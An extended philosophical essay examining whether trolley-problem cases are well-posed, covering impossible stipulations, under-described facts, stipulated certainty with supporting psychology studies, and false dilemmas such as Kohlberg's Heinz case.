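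Weatherson asked whether moral uncertainty works the same way. Kira wants an abortion in a country that imprisons women for it, and her friend Leyla can help her, report her or do neither. Helping is best in an imagined world where abortion is permissible, and reporting is best in one where it is about as bad as murder. Doing neither comes second in both worlds, like staying out of the casino, but Weatherson thought it would be moral cowardice.

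Weber objects that the two worlds can't both be possible. A moral principle stated in sufficiently general terms is true in every possible world if it is true at all. Torture might be harmless in a world of masochists, but a principle about harm would still hold there. So abortion in Kira's circumstances is either permissible in both worlds or wrong in both, and doing neither can't be the best choice. Readers don't notice the problem because they resist only moral claims that they recognise as false, and the morality of abortion is disputed. Weber treats this imaginative resistance as support, not proof, for the view that true general principles hold in every possible world, since philosophers disagree about whether the resistance is real and whether what we can't imagine must be impossible.

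Weber seems to be right about the two worlds, but we can still ask the question about Leyla. An author can stipulate what Leyla believes, including that she is unsure whether abortion is wrong, without stipulating whether it is wrong. Weber repairs another case in this way, about someone who eats meat while unsure whether it is wrong. The first version includes the assumption that eating meat is permissible. Weber drops that assumption and asks whether we could fairly criticise this person for taking the risk.

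None of the standard trolley cases breaks Weber's rule, because Foot and Thomson leave the verdict to the reader.

### The utility monster

Robert Nozick's utility monster is harder to defend. Nozick used it in 1974 against the act-utilitarian belief that every act should maximise total welfare. The monster gains far more from any sacrifice than others lose, so the belief seems to require us to sacrifice everyone to the monster.

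Parfit considers the utility monster deeply impossible. Billions of people would live on starvation rations while the monster got everything else. A small fraction of its resources would relieve all that misery, so for total well-being to be greater this way, the monster's life would have to be millions of times as good as that of anyone we know. Parfit compares the gap to the one between our lives at their best and the life of a barely conscious creature such as an oyster. He thinks it fair to reply that we can't imagine such a life even dimly. A utilitarian could add that if we could imagine it, we might begin to doubt our right to equality with so godlike a being. Parfit still thinks the monster gives a partial test of the belief.

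He contrasts it with his own imaginary population, Z. Everyone in Z has a life barely worth living, but Z has so many people that their total happiness exceeds that of ten billion people with excellent lives. Nobody could produce Z from finite resources, but that is only a technical obstacle. Parfit thinks we can imagine Z, since we can imagine one such life and then suppose that there are very many. This doesn't settle whether our judgements about such numbers are reliable.

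Nozick's objection also works with a less extreme utility monster. Suppose there are two castaways, and one enjoys every extra mouthful of food a little more than the other would. Total happiness is then greatest if the first gets everything beyond what keeps the second alive. Anyone can imagine this case, and an act utilitarian still has to say that the second castaway should go hungry.

### Would the large man stop the trolley?

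Footbridge looks like the most vulnerable of the standard cases. Suppose the trolley weighs 20 tonnes and is moving at 10 metres per second, and the large man weighs 150 kilograms. If the trolley hits him and carries him along, the total momentum stays the same, so the trolley's speed falls to 20,000 × 10 ÷ 20,150, or about 9.93 metres per second, a drop of less than one per cent. To halve its speed he would have to weigh 20 tonnes, and he would then be too heavy to push off the bridge.

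This makes Footbridge improbable, but not contradictory. A body might jam the wheels or knock the trolley off the rails, and Thomson doesn't give the trolley's weight or speed. Weber, following the philosopher Timothy Williamson, says that readers should fill gaps in a case by keeping the imagined world as much like ours as the stipulations allow. A reader of Footbridge should therefore imagine a trolley that a body could stop, rather than new laws of physics. A reader who still finds this implausible can imagine the man landing on a pedal that works an emergency brake. This change gives someone who objected to the push no obvious reason to approve of it.

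Loop also needs a man's body to stop a trolley, and the same repair works there. Driver and Switch could happen on an ordinary tramway, so their stipulations are consistent. None of the five standard cases is therefore contradictory.

A trolley question can have a correct answer even if nobody will ever stand at such a switch, because the question is whether you would be permitted to turn the trolley if you were there. Similarly, "What should you do if this building catches fire?" has a correct answer even if the building never burns. Cicero made much the same point in reply to people who objected that no ring could make its wearer invisible.

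The reply is weaker when the condition is a real contradiction. On Lewis's account, a conditional with an impossible condition is automatically true, so "you may turn it" and "you may not" would both be correct, and the question would be ill-posed. Some logicians reject this account because people seem to reason sensibly about impossible things. As Weber says, a mathematician can ask what would follow if Goldbach's conjecture about prime numbers were false, whether or not it is true.

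Even on their view, it would be hard to say what follows from the story of the driver who can stop in time but will kill somebody whatever he does. The sensible reply is to point out the conflict and ask the author which stipulation to keep. If the author keeps only the stipulation that the driver will kill somebody whatever he does, the story is much like Driver, and if the author keeps only the stipulation that he can stop in time, he should brake.

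## Cases that leave out facts the verdict depends on

All five standard cases describe something that could happen, but each fits many situations because no author can mention everything. Thomson doesn't give the colour of the trolley in Switch, which is irrelevant to the verdict. Popular versions of the case also leave out how the one person came to be on the side track, and this omission is more troubling because the verdict may depend on it. People who answer a trolley question with "it depends" often have an omission like this in mind.

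### The two-completions test

A completion of a case is a version that adds facts without contradicting the original. A case is under-described when two of its completions call for opposite verdicts. Suppose you see a man pulling a screaming child into a car, and someone asks whether you may stop him by force. You may if he is kidnapping her, but not if he is her father and she doesn't want to leave the playground.

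The test should cover only completions that a reasonable reader might take the author to mean. Otherwise nearly every case would fail it. A reader of Switch could suppose that the five are on their way to blow up a school, since Thomson never denies it. But readers normally assume that an author would have mentioned something like that, much as Jaynes assumed that Bertrand would have mentioned anything his answer depended on. The question about the child still fails this narrower test, because nothing in it indicates whether the author means the father or the kidnapper.

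### What the people on the track were promised

Thomson filled in the missing facts in several ways in her 1976 article, as Mahon (2021) describes in *Murderer At The Switch*. In one version, the person on the side track is a convalescent from the City Hospital, having lunch there at the Mayor's invitation. A course handout, *Thomson, Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (2022), adds that the Mayor has opened a picnic spot on the track and guaranteed that no trolley will come, and that the convalescent would never have eaten there otherwise. The five are workmen whose employer has warned them of the danger and pays them extra for it. Thomson thinks it would be wrong to turn the trolley onto the convalescent.

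In another version, the one is a schoolboy who climbed a fence and ignored all the warning signs, and the five are regular workmen repairing the track. "At the risk of seeming hardhearted about schoolboys", Thomson says the trolley must be turned. If nobody on either track has a special claim to safety, she held in 1976 that turning is permissible but not required. The trolley, the tracks and the numbers are the same in all three versions, but the verdict is that turning is forbidden in the first, required in the second and optional in the third.

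For Thomson, a claim is looser than a right, and people can have claims on good things as well as against bad ones. The handout retells her story of the Health-Pebble, a stone that cures the sick and is drifting towards one dying man on a beach. He needs all of it, while five other people there need only a fifth each. Whether a swimmer may push it towards the five depends on facts such as whether they are villains who made him ill. Her rule for trolleys is that you may turn one onto a person only if that person has no more claim against being hit than any of the five has. Readers can therefore also use the rule to identify which missing facts matter.

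It also matters who put the people on the track. In Thomson's 1985 article, gangsters tied up a workman. Kahn (2024), in *Kantian Trolleyology*, suggests a case in which you put the five there yourself and set the trolley going. If you then leave the switch alone, you will have murdered five people. Foot's explanation seems to favour turning, since you will kill somebody either way, but the man on the side track could fairly ask why he should die to reduce the number of your victims. Someone who is sure about ordinary Switch could easily be unsure about this case.

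Thomson thought it mattered much less whether the person at the switch had any authority over it. She wrote in 1976 that being a driver rather than a passenger couldn't make so large a difference to what someone may do, and in 1985 that even "a mere bystander" may intervene. But a bystander could be an off-duty signaller who knows the tramway's emergency rules, or a tourist who can't legally touch the equipment.

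### Wood on rights, roles and laws

The Kantian philosopher Allen Wood thinks people need facts like these to judge. In "Humanity as End in Itself", a commentary published in Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011), he argues that trolley cases leave out the rights, roles and laws on which moral judgement normally relies. Kahn quotes a 2008 version of the argument, in which Wood points out that it would surely be illegal for a mere bystander to touch the switches. Wood adds that even when people agree about a trolley case, it is seldom clear which moral beliefs their agreement reflects. If they have assumed different facts, they may be agreeing about different cases. Barbara Fried, who isn't a Kantian, also objects that the cases lack information that "in real life changes the moral complexion of tragic choices".

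The law against touching switches probably has little effect on the verdict by itself. If the side track were empty, hardly anyone would think the bystander should let five people die rather than break a tramway regulation. The law could matter more if people relied on it. Perhaps the man on the side track works without a lookout because only the signaller may send trolleys his way. The law would then give him roughly the same assurance that the Mayor's guarantee gave the convalescent, and it could change the verdict for the same reason. Wood seems right that a law can be a relevant missing fact, but Thomson's rule about claims already allows for this.

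Roles cause more trouble when we compare two cases, as we do in the trolley problem. If Switch and Transplant omit the same fact, it can explain why readers judge the cases differently only if they fill it in differently for each. They may do so because a healthy man who walks into a hospital expects the doctors there not to harm him, while people who work on tram tracks know that trolleys are dangerous. A reader might then condemn the surgeon for betraying a patient, and we would learn little from the comparison about killing and letting die.

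We can check whether betrayal explains the verdict by having the surgeon seize a stranger in the street instead. Few people will think better of the surgeon for that, so betrayal can't be the whole explanation. Foot made a similar check by replacing her judge with a private individual. Each change takes about a sentence, which suggests that when a case leaves out someone's role, we should ask a further question rather than abandon the case.

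Kahn thinks many of Wood's criticisms are justified but points out that Wood takes a firm stand on what the agents in some of these cases ought to do, which weakens the complaint. Kant's best-known example, in which a murderer comes to the door and asks where your friend is, is about as cartoonish as a trolley case. Wood also concedes that human vulnerability and wickedness will probably always leave us with some "stark trade-offs" between people's deepest interests, so his objection can't be that such choices never arise.

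### Kitcher, Scruton and O'Neill

In *The Lure of the Peak*, a review of Parfit's book, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (2012) takes up Wood's complaint and remarks that Parfit left this part of Wood's critique unanswered. Kitcher describes a reader's unease at judging matters of life and death on "cursory and rigged information". Anyone standing on the footbridge would want to know whether they could dislodge the large man, whether he would fall in the right way, and whether they could give a signal instead. They might even try to persuade him to jump, or offer to jump with him. Parfit's version replaces the push with a remote-controlled trapdoor, but Kitcher says this only raises new questions, such as whether opening the trapdoor would stop the train even if nobody fell through it.

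Information is "cursory" if the author has left something out, and "rigged" if the author has stipulated something that a real agent would have to find out. Most of Kitcher's questions are about rigged information. Thomson ruled out every other way of stopping the trolley. A reader may resent this, but Thomson didn't leave it out, so these questions don't show that Footbridge is under-described.

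Kitcher also argues that our capacity for judgement developed in situations where we can look around and ask questions, and that it may not work properly when an author forbids this. He says that when lecturers put such cases to an audience, only people committed to a theory answer confidently, while everyone else sits in uncomfortable silence. Thomson's audiences seem to have been more willing to answer. If our judgement may not work properly in these cases, we have a reason to distrust the answers, and it could be a good one even if the story included every relevant fact.

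Roger Scruton (2014) objects in *Parfit the Perfectionist* that trolley problems leave out personal relations. He thinks moral feeling has its roots in these relations, and that trolley problems have a destructive effect on ethical reasoning. Facts about personal relations can certainly change a verdict. Many people who think a passer-by must save five strangers by turning the trolley towards a sixth will say that she may leave the switch alone if the person on the side track is her daughter. But readers don't usually wonder about this, because they assume everyone in Switch is a stranger, and Thomson would surely have mentioned a daughter.

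Scruton's deeper objection comes from his view that moral reasoning grows out of what Peter Strawson called reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude, which people feel towards those who treat them badly or well. On this view, a story about strangers who never meet may leave out what moral judgement is mostly about. Yet Thomson's 1976 explanation is fairly close to Scruton's, because what someone could complain of is similar to what they could reasonably resent. As Mahon quotes her, the one person "cannot complain" if we do something to the trolley, provided he had no greater claim than the others, but he can complain if we do something to *him*. Scruton also notes that R. M. Hare, a utilitarian, disliked trolley problems for a different reason. Hare thought they were the last resort of people trying to resist utilitarianism.

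Onora O'Neill, another philosopher in the Kantian tradition, discusses an earlier stage of deciding in "The Power of Example" (1986). She points out that real agents must first work out what their problem is, because nobody describes it for them. A person walking beside a tramline might hear shouting and see a speeding trolley, but not realise there was anything to decide until it had passed. Someone who answers Switch skips this stage, because Thomson has already picked out the trolley, the switch and the six people as what matters. O'Neill's point doesn't make the question ill-posed, since a reader can still judge correctly what to do in the situation Thomson describes. But a correct answer is not evidence that the reader would have recognised the situation.

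### Thin cases and thick ones

Heywood and Reed (2023) review anthropologists' version of this dispute in *Off the Rails*. Anthropologists try to describe people's lives "thickly", with their history, relationships and circumstances. A trolley case is thin because its author gives the characters no background and no relations with one another. Webb Keane objects that the cases cover a few moments and focus on a single individual, unlike much of ethical life. Michael Lambek wants to study ordinary ethics rather than hypothetical instances. Veena Das argues that some experiences can be conveyed only by examples, not by arguments.

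Heywood and Reed illustrate the thick approach with a study of orangutan conservation by Liana Chua and colleagues. In Indonesian Borneo, conservation workers were loading caged orangutans onto boats and fitting the cages with floats. A villager called Bapa Dini observed that only the orangutans were getting life jackets, and that nobody seemed to mind whether local people drowned. Chua and colleagues ask who gets a life jacket and who decides, and answer by describing the interests of the villagers, the charities, the governments and the orangutans. Anyone deciding how a conservation charity should spend its money would need to know about these interests. A philosopher could make the question thin by stipulating one life jacket, one villager and one orangutan, but the answer would be of little use to the charity.

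Heywood and Reed defend thin cases, replying that the people who write them leave out context on purpose. The psychologist Joshua Greene says that trolley problems were never meant as stand-ins for real transport emergencies. They are often meant to test whether our judgements are consistent, and extra detail can make that harder. The sociologist Kieran Healy makes a similar point about his own field in a 2017 article. He argues that adding detail doesn't necessarily improve an idea, especially if someone removed that detail for a reason.

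The defence works against Keane and Lambek, since a case can be unlike most of ethical life and still have a definite verdict. Das's objection is harder to answer, because if some morally relevant knowledge never fits into a short description, an author who tries to list every relevant fact will always miss something. But Das thinks that examples can convey this knowledge, so someone could test whether it matters to Switch by telling the story at the length of a novel, keeping all of Thomson's stipulations, and seeing whether readers changed their minds. Until someone does this, the possibility that readers would change their minds is a weak reason for refusing to answer the short version.

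### The anonymous agent

According to PsyPost's *Three problems with using the trolley dilemma in moral philosophy*, Guy Crain's 2023 article "Three Shortcomings of the Trolley Method of Moral Philosophy" grants that trolley cases have educational and psychological value but objects to their dominance in moral philosophy. Some of Crain's objections concern high stakes and unrealistic decisions. Another is that authors tell readers almost nothing about the agent. Crain thinks readers, whatever their own background, fill the gap with a person from a Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) society. In practice, this leaves out other kinds of agent, and the trolley method "is not ethics for everyone".

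Stoner and Swartwood (2025), in *In Defense of the Trolley Method*, say they don't see this in their classrooms, where students from non-WEIRD communities often supply details from their own experience. But even if Crain is right and everyone pictures George Clooney as the surgeon in Transplant, they will still judge that he may not kill a healthy person for organs, and this judgement conflicts with the target belief whoever the surgeon is.

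Stoner and Swartwood rewrite the case to show what happens when an author gives the agent a biography. Their surgeon, Sara, is a 37-year-old divorced mother of two who grew up in a conservative Muslim home and now quietly thinks of herself as agnostic. Her parents have begun to make peace with her after the divorce. She has large student loans, misses her children, and worries that she has grown too attached to her patients. Stoner and Swartwood then ask whether Sara should murder an innocent bystander to save five of those patients. The case reads like a parody because nothing in her biography bears on the answer.

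The reply works well for Transplant, but Stoner and Swartwood chose details that obviously don't matter. The passer-by in Switch could be the workman's mother, or a guard whose job is to protect him, and those details might well matter. Stoner and Swartwood admit that when their students write cases for one another, readers sometimes supply a culturally specific detail that reverses the verdict the author wanted. They call such a case "problematically under-described". They claim only that leaving the agent anonymous doesn't usually have this effect. They also warn that a counterexample can fail even if everyone agrees about it, since everyone's judgement might be mistaken.

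### When silence matters

Whether an omission spoils a case depends on the belief the case is meant to test. Transplant tests the belief that killing one person to save five is always permissible. If any way of filling in the missing facts makes it wrong for the surgeon to operate, that belief is false, even if other ways make it permissible. A reader who says "It depends on what the hospital promised the man" has already given up the belief, because the promise doesn't change how many people are killed or saved.

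If Switch is meant to refute the belief that killing one is always worse than letting five die, the trespassing schoolboy does so, provided that Thomson is right about him. But Foot said only that the duty not to injure is *generally* stricter than the duty to help, and someone who agrees with her could reply that the boy weakened his claim to safety by climbing the fence. To challenge Foot's more modest view, Thomson needs a version in which the one person has as strong a claim to safety as each of the five.

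Thomson can supply the missing fact by adding one sentence to the story. A reader who still wants to say "it depends" then has to name another missing fact and explain how it would change the verdict on the belief she is testing. The workmen's ages and Sara's student loans would not change it.

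## Stipulated certainty about the outcomes

No matter how much detail Thomson adds to Switch, her passer-by still knows exactly who will live and who will die with either choice. Few people could work this out in the seconds before a trolley arrives.

Thomson stipulates both that turning the trolley will save the five and that the passer-by knows it will. If the passer-by didn't know, turning the trolley would be a gamble, even if it was going to succeed. Most critics of certainty object to the stipulation about what the passer-by knows.

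### Fried on certainty and risk

Fried (2012) objects that certainty about the outcomes makes trolley cases a poor guide to nearly everything else. Her essay, *What does matter? The case for killing the trolley problem (or letting it die)*, reviews Parfit's *On What Matters*.

Fried starts from four features that these cases share. The agent knows in advance, and for certain, what each choice will lead to. The agent is an individual, never an institution. The potential victims are identifiable people close by. The decision is one-off, so readers never ask whether the principle behind it would still work across many cases.

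Fried says that philosophers who reject consequentialism have been using trolley cases to refine their principles for forty years. But outside crime, she says, virtually all the harm people do to others comes from useful activities that put someone at risk before anyone can tell whom. She argues that principles drawn from trolley cases can't tell us when such activities are permissible, and that if they can't help with risk, they have marginal significance at best.

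A principle against killing innocent people is hard to apply when deaths are uncertain. Suppose a tram service has a 1 in 5,000 chance of killing a pedestrian each day. If the principle covers every risk of death, it forbids the trams, along with most of modern life. If it covers only certain death, it allows the company to save money on brakes even when that makes deaths more likely. One compromise is to forbid only risks above a threshold, say a 50 per cent chance of killing somebody. Each day's service falls far below that, but over thirty years the chance of at least one death is about 89 per cent. The threshold therefore allows the trams if the city decides each day separately, but forbids them if it decides once for all thirty years.

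Footbridge raises a similar problem if pushing the large man will certainly kill him but has only a 60 per cent chance of stopping the trolley. The expected number of deaths is then 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 3 if you push him and 5 if you don't. Someone who cares only about minimising expected deaths should push whenever the chance of success is above 20 per cent. Someone who thinks it wrong to push when success is certain will presumably also think it wrong here, since the man still dies and the five are less likely to be saved.

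So doubt about whether the push would save the five doesn't change the usual verdict, but doubt about whether it would kill the man is harder to deal with. If he had only a one in a thousand chance of dying, and pushing him still had a 60 per cent chance of saving five people, many who reject the original push would probably accept this one. Neither a principle against killing one person as a means of saving others nor Thomson's version of Footbridge shows where between these two cases the push becomes permissible.

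Doubt also affects the standard cases unequally. When success is certain, acting leads to exactly one death in both Switch and Footbridge. If the switch has only a 60 per cent chance of working, the expected number of deaths is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6, because the man on the side track survives if it fails. With the same chance of success in Footbridge, the expected number is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 6 = 3, because the man who is pushed dies either way.

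Some philosophers think they can extend the principles to risk. Lillehammer describes a reply by Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless, who count imposing a risk as a kind of harm in itself. They think innocent people have a right against it, though other considerations can override that right. They also think that harming people directly is harder to justify than harming them indirectly, other things being equal. If this supports a version of double effect for deaths that are certain, they argue, it supports a probabilistic version too. The 60 per cent push would then need more justification than the tram service, because the pusher uses the man, while the tram company endangers people only as a by-product. In the same collection, William FitzPatrick's defence of turning the trolley in Switch already involves risk, because it appeals to reasonable norms for sharing the risk of death in public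 spaces.

If either approach works, Fried is wrong that the principles can't be extended. But someone would still have to decide how much weight to give a 1 in 5,000 risk, and it is hard to see how they could get that number from a trolley case.

But even if Fried is right, trolley questions can have correct answers. A principle can be true when deaths are certain and useless otherwise. Transplant also still refutes the belief it was meant to refute, because that belief covers surgeons who are certain as well as surgeons who are guessing. Fried's later book on the limits of nonconsequentialist thought, *Facing Up to Scarcity*, seems to have the same target. According to Vallentyne's review, she argues against attaching much moral significance to highly simplified thought experiments.

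### Yudkowsky's two-part answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, argues more directly in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) that no human could know what the philosopher says the agent knows.

Yudkowsky suggests that humans evolved to believe sincerely that they should seize power for the good of the tribe, and then to use it for their own benefit. So your belief that everyone would gain if you took over may not be much evidence that they would. He calls this running on "corrupted hardware". People who know they have this fault can protect themselves with a flat rule, such as not murdering for the good of the tribe even when murder would be good for the tribe.

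Yudkowsky then imagines a philosopher who asks about pushing someone in front of a train, stipulating that this is the only way to save five people and is certain to work. He replies that in a society of artificial intelligences with no inbuilt tendency to be corrupted by power, it would be right to kill the one, and the others would all agree. But he refuses to extend this answer to himself, because a human can't be in the state of knowledge the philosopher describes. His reply thus begins with an ordinary verdict on the stipulated case and then gives a corrective answer, because it denies that the person answering could ever be the agent.

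Some arithmetic shows why a consequentialist might want such a rule. Suppose people occasionally become certain that killing one person is the only way to save five. Killing saves four lives on balance if they are right and loses one life if they are wrong, so acting on these convictions does more good than harm only if more than one in five is correct. If one in fifty is correct, then fifty people who feel equally sure and act on their convictions will kill fifty people and save five.

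Yudkowsky admits that his reply seems to him "like a dodge". He thinks the universe is unkind enough that philosophers can fairly make us consider such situations. He adds that every legal system embodies some answer to how many innocent people it may jail to catch the guilty, even if nobody writes the number down.

Readers raised other objections in the comments. One pointed out that Hare had already discussed all this, with angels in place of artificial intelligences. In Hare's two-level utilitarianism, ordinary people follow simple rules, while an imaginary archangel who reasons perfectly calculates case by case.

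Two more readers thought Yudkowsky was wrong to blame a bias towards self-interest, because the consequences of an act are hard to predict even when the agent's motives are pure. They seem to be right about Footbridge. The person who pushes the large man gains no power or money, so self-interest is a poor reason to distrust their belief that his body will stop the trolley. The difficulty of predicting collisions is a much better reason, but an incorruptible machine on the bridge would also have some difficulty predicting them.

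Another reader asked how anyone could trust such machines when corrupted humans would have to build them. The question casts doubt on whether Yudkowsky's ideal agent will ever exist. The first part of his answer could still be true, because it is only about what would be right for such an agent.

A reader asked about killing one person to save 500, or some unimaginably large number. On the arithmetic above, killing one to save 500 does more good than harm if more than one conviction in 500 is correct, so a rule that makes sense for five lives may not make sense for 500. Someone replied that higher stakes make it even more important not to trust the feeling that a plan will work. This justifies keeping the rule only if people's convictions become less reliable roughly as fast as the stakes grow. Perhaps they do, but nobody in the exchange gave evidence for it.

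Yudkowsky's refusal also proves less than it seems to. An author can stipulate what a character knows, just as she can stipulate how much he weighs. His argument shows that people who feel certain are often wrong, which leaves room for somebody who is certain for good reasons and happens to be right. (The objection may do more damage to the ticking bomb argument for torture, where an interrogator has to be certain about what a prisoner knows.)

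Anyone who still can't accept the stipulation can consider a version in which you have excellent evidence that the switch will work and are 95 per cent confident that it will. The expected number of deaths from turning the trolley rises from 1 to 1.2, compared with 5 from leaving it alone. This difference seems unlikely to change many people's minds. Humans can be 95 per cent confident of something, so this version of Switch doesn't require superhuman knowledge.

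### What respondents believe

Psychologists have found that many people don't accept the stipulated outcomes. Shou, Olney and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, gave 84 people eighteen dilemmas, each rewritten so that killing one person would save five. For each one, they chose the option they thought morally better and then estimated the probabilities of four outcomes. The dilemmas stated that these outcomes "will" happen, so every estimate should have been 100 per cent. But respondents gave 100 per cent in only 13.6 per cent of their estimates of whether killing the one would save the five.

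The table gives the average estimates for three of the standard cases, along with the share of respondents who chose to kill the one.

| Case | Five survive if the agent acts | One dies if the agent acts | Five die if the agent does nothing | One survives if the agent does nothing | Chose to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 83.6% | 80.3% | 77.1% | 78.2% | 55% |
| Transplant | 70.2% | 89.5% | 74.6% | 84.2% | 23% |
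| Footbridge | 68.5% | 86.4% | 74.5% | 86.8% | 24% |

Respondents thought the switch was more likely to work than the large man, although the wording was equally definite about both. Across the eighteen dilemmas, people were more likely to choose killing if they thought it more likely to work, or thought the five more likely to die otherwise. To test whether people had adjusted their estimates afterwards to justify their choices, Shou and colleagues repeated four dilemmas with an extra option that was obviously better or worse than the other two, and the estimates barely changed.

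The averages don't support the idea that people reject the push because they expect it to fail. If we assume that the five live or die together, respondents' estimates for Footbridge work out to about 2.4 deaths from pushing and 3.9 from doing nothing. So respondents on average expected pushing to save lives, and three-quarters of them still chose not to push. The expected benefit was larger in Switch, with 1.6 deaths from diverting the trolley and 4.1 from doing nothing, which may explain part of the difference between the two cases.

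People may doubt an outcome even when the author has declared it certain. Joshua Greene and colleagues had noticed something similar in 2009, when people who expected an act to turn out worse in the real world also approved of it less in the story. Greene's team called this "unconscious realism". Shou and colleagues suspected that the word "will" was partly responsible for the doubt, because people often use it for what they merely expect, as when they say that a battery will last an hour and a half.

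To test this, Shou and colleagues gave 272 other people a set of dilemmas in one of two wordings. One group read, for example, that the five workers "will survive", and the other read that there was a "100% chance" of it. In Footbridge, 35.5 per cent of the first group and 43.3 per cent of the second chose to push. In Switch, the figures were 78.3 and 82.1 per cent. Across all the dilemmas, the percentages made people significantly more willing to kill. Shou and colleagues acknowledge that numbers might encourage people to calculate, and that some people may doubt "100%" as well. Even with the numerical wording, more than half refused to push in Footbridge and fewer than a fifth refused to turn the trolley in Switch, so better wording evidently doesn't remove the difference between the two cases.

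People may doubt the options in a dilemma as well as the outcomes. In *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life*, Körner and Deutsch (2022) asked 545 German speakers, mostly students, to rate dilemmas on seven-point scales. The plausibility score combined ratings of whether the acts would probably have the stated consequences and whether it was plausible that there was no better alternative. Fifteen trolley-type dilemmas averaged 3.53. Among them, Footbridge had the lowest plausibility score, 2.59, and the highest absurdity score, 5.90.

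Körner and Deutsch compared these with 38 dilemmas based on historical events. In one, the head of France's biomedicine agency in 2007 must decide whether to let some hospitals use a new criterion of death for organ donors. Many more patients would get organs, but a few donors who might have been revived would die. An institution is imposing a small risk on people nobody can identify, which is much closer to the decisions that Fried says trolley cases ignore. Respondents rated the historical dilemmas more plausible, with an average of 4.18, and spent slightly longer on them per word.

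Across all the dilemmas, people were more willing to endorse the suggested act when they found the story more plausible. Körner and colleagues had earlier found the same effect in experiments that deliberately varied plausibility. But implausibility can't be the main reason people reject Transplant. Respondents found it nearly as plausible as the ordinary trolley dilemma (3.81 versus 3.95) but rated the killing far less appropriate (1.55 versus 4.01 out of 7).

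### Moral judgements and choices of action

Two French experiments suggest that disbelief affects what people say they would do more than what they think is right. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* (Carron, Blanc and Brigaud, 2022) presents a Covid dilemma in which the head of a hospital department can save five new patients by taking oxygen from one patient in critical condition. In a second version, contaminated water has poisoned the patients and the hospital is short of antibiotics. The 140 people who took part in January 2021 found the Covid version more realistic, but this made no significant difference to their answers.

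Carron and colleagues next varied the plausibility of the act itself in a study of 320 students. The more plausible versions guaranteed that taking the oxygen or antibiotics would save the five, and explained why the doctor couldn't transfer patients, share the supply or get more from another hospital. Students who read these versions were more willing to say that they *would* take the supply from the one patient, but their ratings of how *appropriate* this was didn't differ significantly from other students'. Even after these explanations, they rated the plausibility that no better alternative existed at only 3.12 out of 6 on average.

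Carron, Brigaud and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas*. They gave 334 psychology students Footbridge and two other dilemmas. Half read each story before answering, while the rest saw only the questions, which named the act and its purpose. The stories stated that killing was the only way and that it would work. Reading them made students more willing to act but didn't change their moral judgements. Students who read the stories also found the killing slightly more plausible, which accounted for about a sixth of the effect on their choices.

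Doubts about whether a plan will work could plausibly put people off acting without changing their view of its morality. But it is too early to conclude that disbelief doesn't affect moral judgement. Shou and colleagues asked which option was *morally* better, and their wording affected the answers. Körner's earlier experiments also found an effect on ratings of appropriateness. The French results come from a few dilemmas and mostly from young women studying at one university.

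### Answering a different question

A respondent who rejects the push because they think the large man has a 68 per cent chance of stopping the trolley is judging a different case from Thomson's, which stipulates that he will stop it. Their doubt doesn't change the correct verdict on Thomson's case, if there is one. Similarly, a pupil who is asked how often a fair coin lands heads may answer wrongly because they suspect the coin is weighted, but the question is still well-posed.

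Researchers have to consider which question people answered. Greene and colleagues asked respondents to suspend disbelief and excluded those who said they couldn't. Shou and colleagues suggest collecting people's probability estimates and accounting for them in the analysis. This seems better than excluding people, because those who readily believe that the large man's body would stop the trolley may also differ from others in their moral views.

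Doubt about whether the push would work matters most for people who reject it. Those who think it wrong even when it is sure to work would also think it wrong with a 68 per cent chance of success, so doubt doesn't change their answer. But someone who rejects a push that they expect to fail might accept one that they knew would succeed, and a survey that records only their choice would count them among those who think it wrong to kill one person to save five.

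## Options missing from the list

Many of the French students who read about the doctor doubted that taking oxygen from one patient was the only way to save five. People with this kind of doubt often call a trolley case a false dilemma.

In a false dilemma, someone presents a set of options as complete when at least one more exists. Suppose a councillor argues that the town must either close its library or go bankrupt, that it can't go bankrupt, and that it must therefore close the library. The argument is valid, but its first premise is false if the town could raise a tax instead. The question "Should we close the library or go bankrupt?" has the same fault, and "We should raise a tax" is a corrective answer to it.

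This objection is harder to make against a story, because the author decides what the characters can do. It works if the author has left an option open without noticing, or if somebody applies the verdict to a real situation with more options than the story.

A choice between doing something and not doing it always covers every possibility, but the second option can turn out in several ways. If a town keeps its library open instead of closing it, for example, it might raise a tax, sack the mayor or go bankrupt. An author creates a false dilemma by describing the second option as though it could turn out in only one way.

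Some added options remove the conflict. If the trolley in Driver had working brakes, for example, the driver could stop and nobody would die. Other added options would still leave somebody to die, but they change what we think of the options already on the list.

### Heinz and Amy

The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg studied moral development by asking young people about dilemmas and scoring their reasons. His best-known case, in the version the University of Illinois reproduces as *The story of Heinz*, is about a woman dying of cancer and a local druggist who has discovered a drug that might save her. The druggist charges $2,000, ten times what the drug costs him to make. The woman's husband, Heinz, tries to borrow the money from everyone he knows but raises only about half. The druggist refuses to lower the price or wait for the rest, so Heinz breaks into the store to steal the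 drug. Kohlberg asked whether Heinz should have done that.

Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg at Harvard, compared two eleven-year-olds' answers in her book *In a Different Voice* (1982). Jake thought Heinz should steal the drug because a life is worth more than money. He said the dilemma was "sort of like a math problem". Amy thought Heinz shouldn't steal, but that his wife shouldn't die either. She suggested that he could perhaps get a loan, or talk with the druggist until they found another way. She also worried that Heinz might go to jail, and that his wife might then fall ill again with nobody to get her more of the drug.

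The interviewer kept repeating the question, and Amy became less sure of herself. On Kohlberg's scale, her answers seemed a full stage less mature than Jake's. Gilligan thought the interviewer had misunderstood Amy. The interviewer wanted to know whether Heinz should steal the drug or do nothing, but Amy assumed he should do something for his wife and was trying to work out what.

Kohlberg had already ruled out most of Amy's alternatives to theft. Heinz has tried to borrow the money and has bargained with the druggist, so suggesting either is much like telling Foot's driver to brake. But the druggist has refused only once that we know of, and the money Heinz has raised is about five times what the drug cost to make, so it's plausible that the druggist might still agree. Kohlberg also doesn't mention a bank, a charity or the woman's doctor.

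Amy's worry about jail concerns what happens after the theft, which Kohlberg leaves open. It doesn't depend on a missing option, because it would still be a reason against stealing if Heinz had no other way to get the drug.

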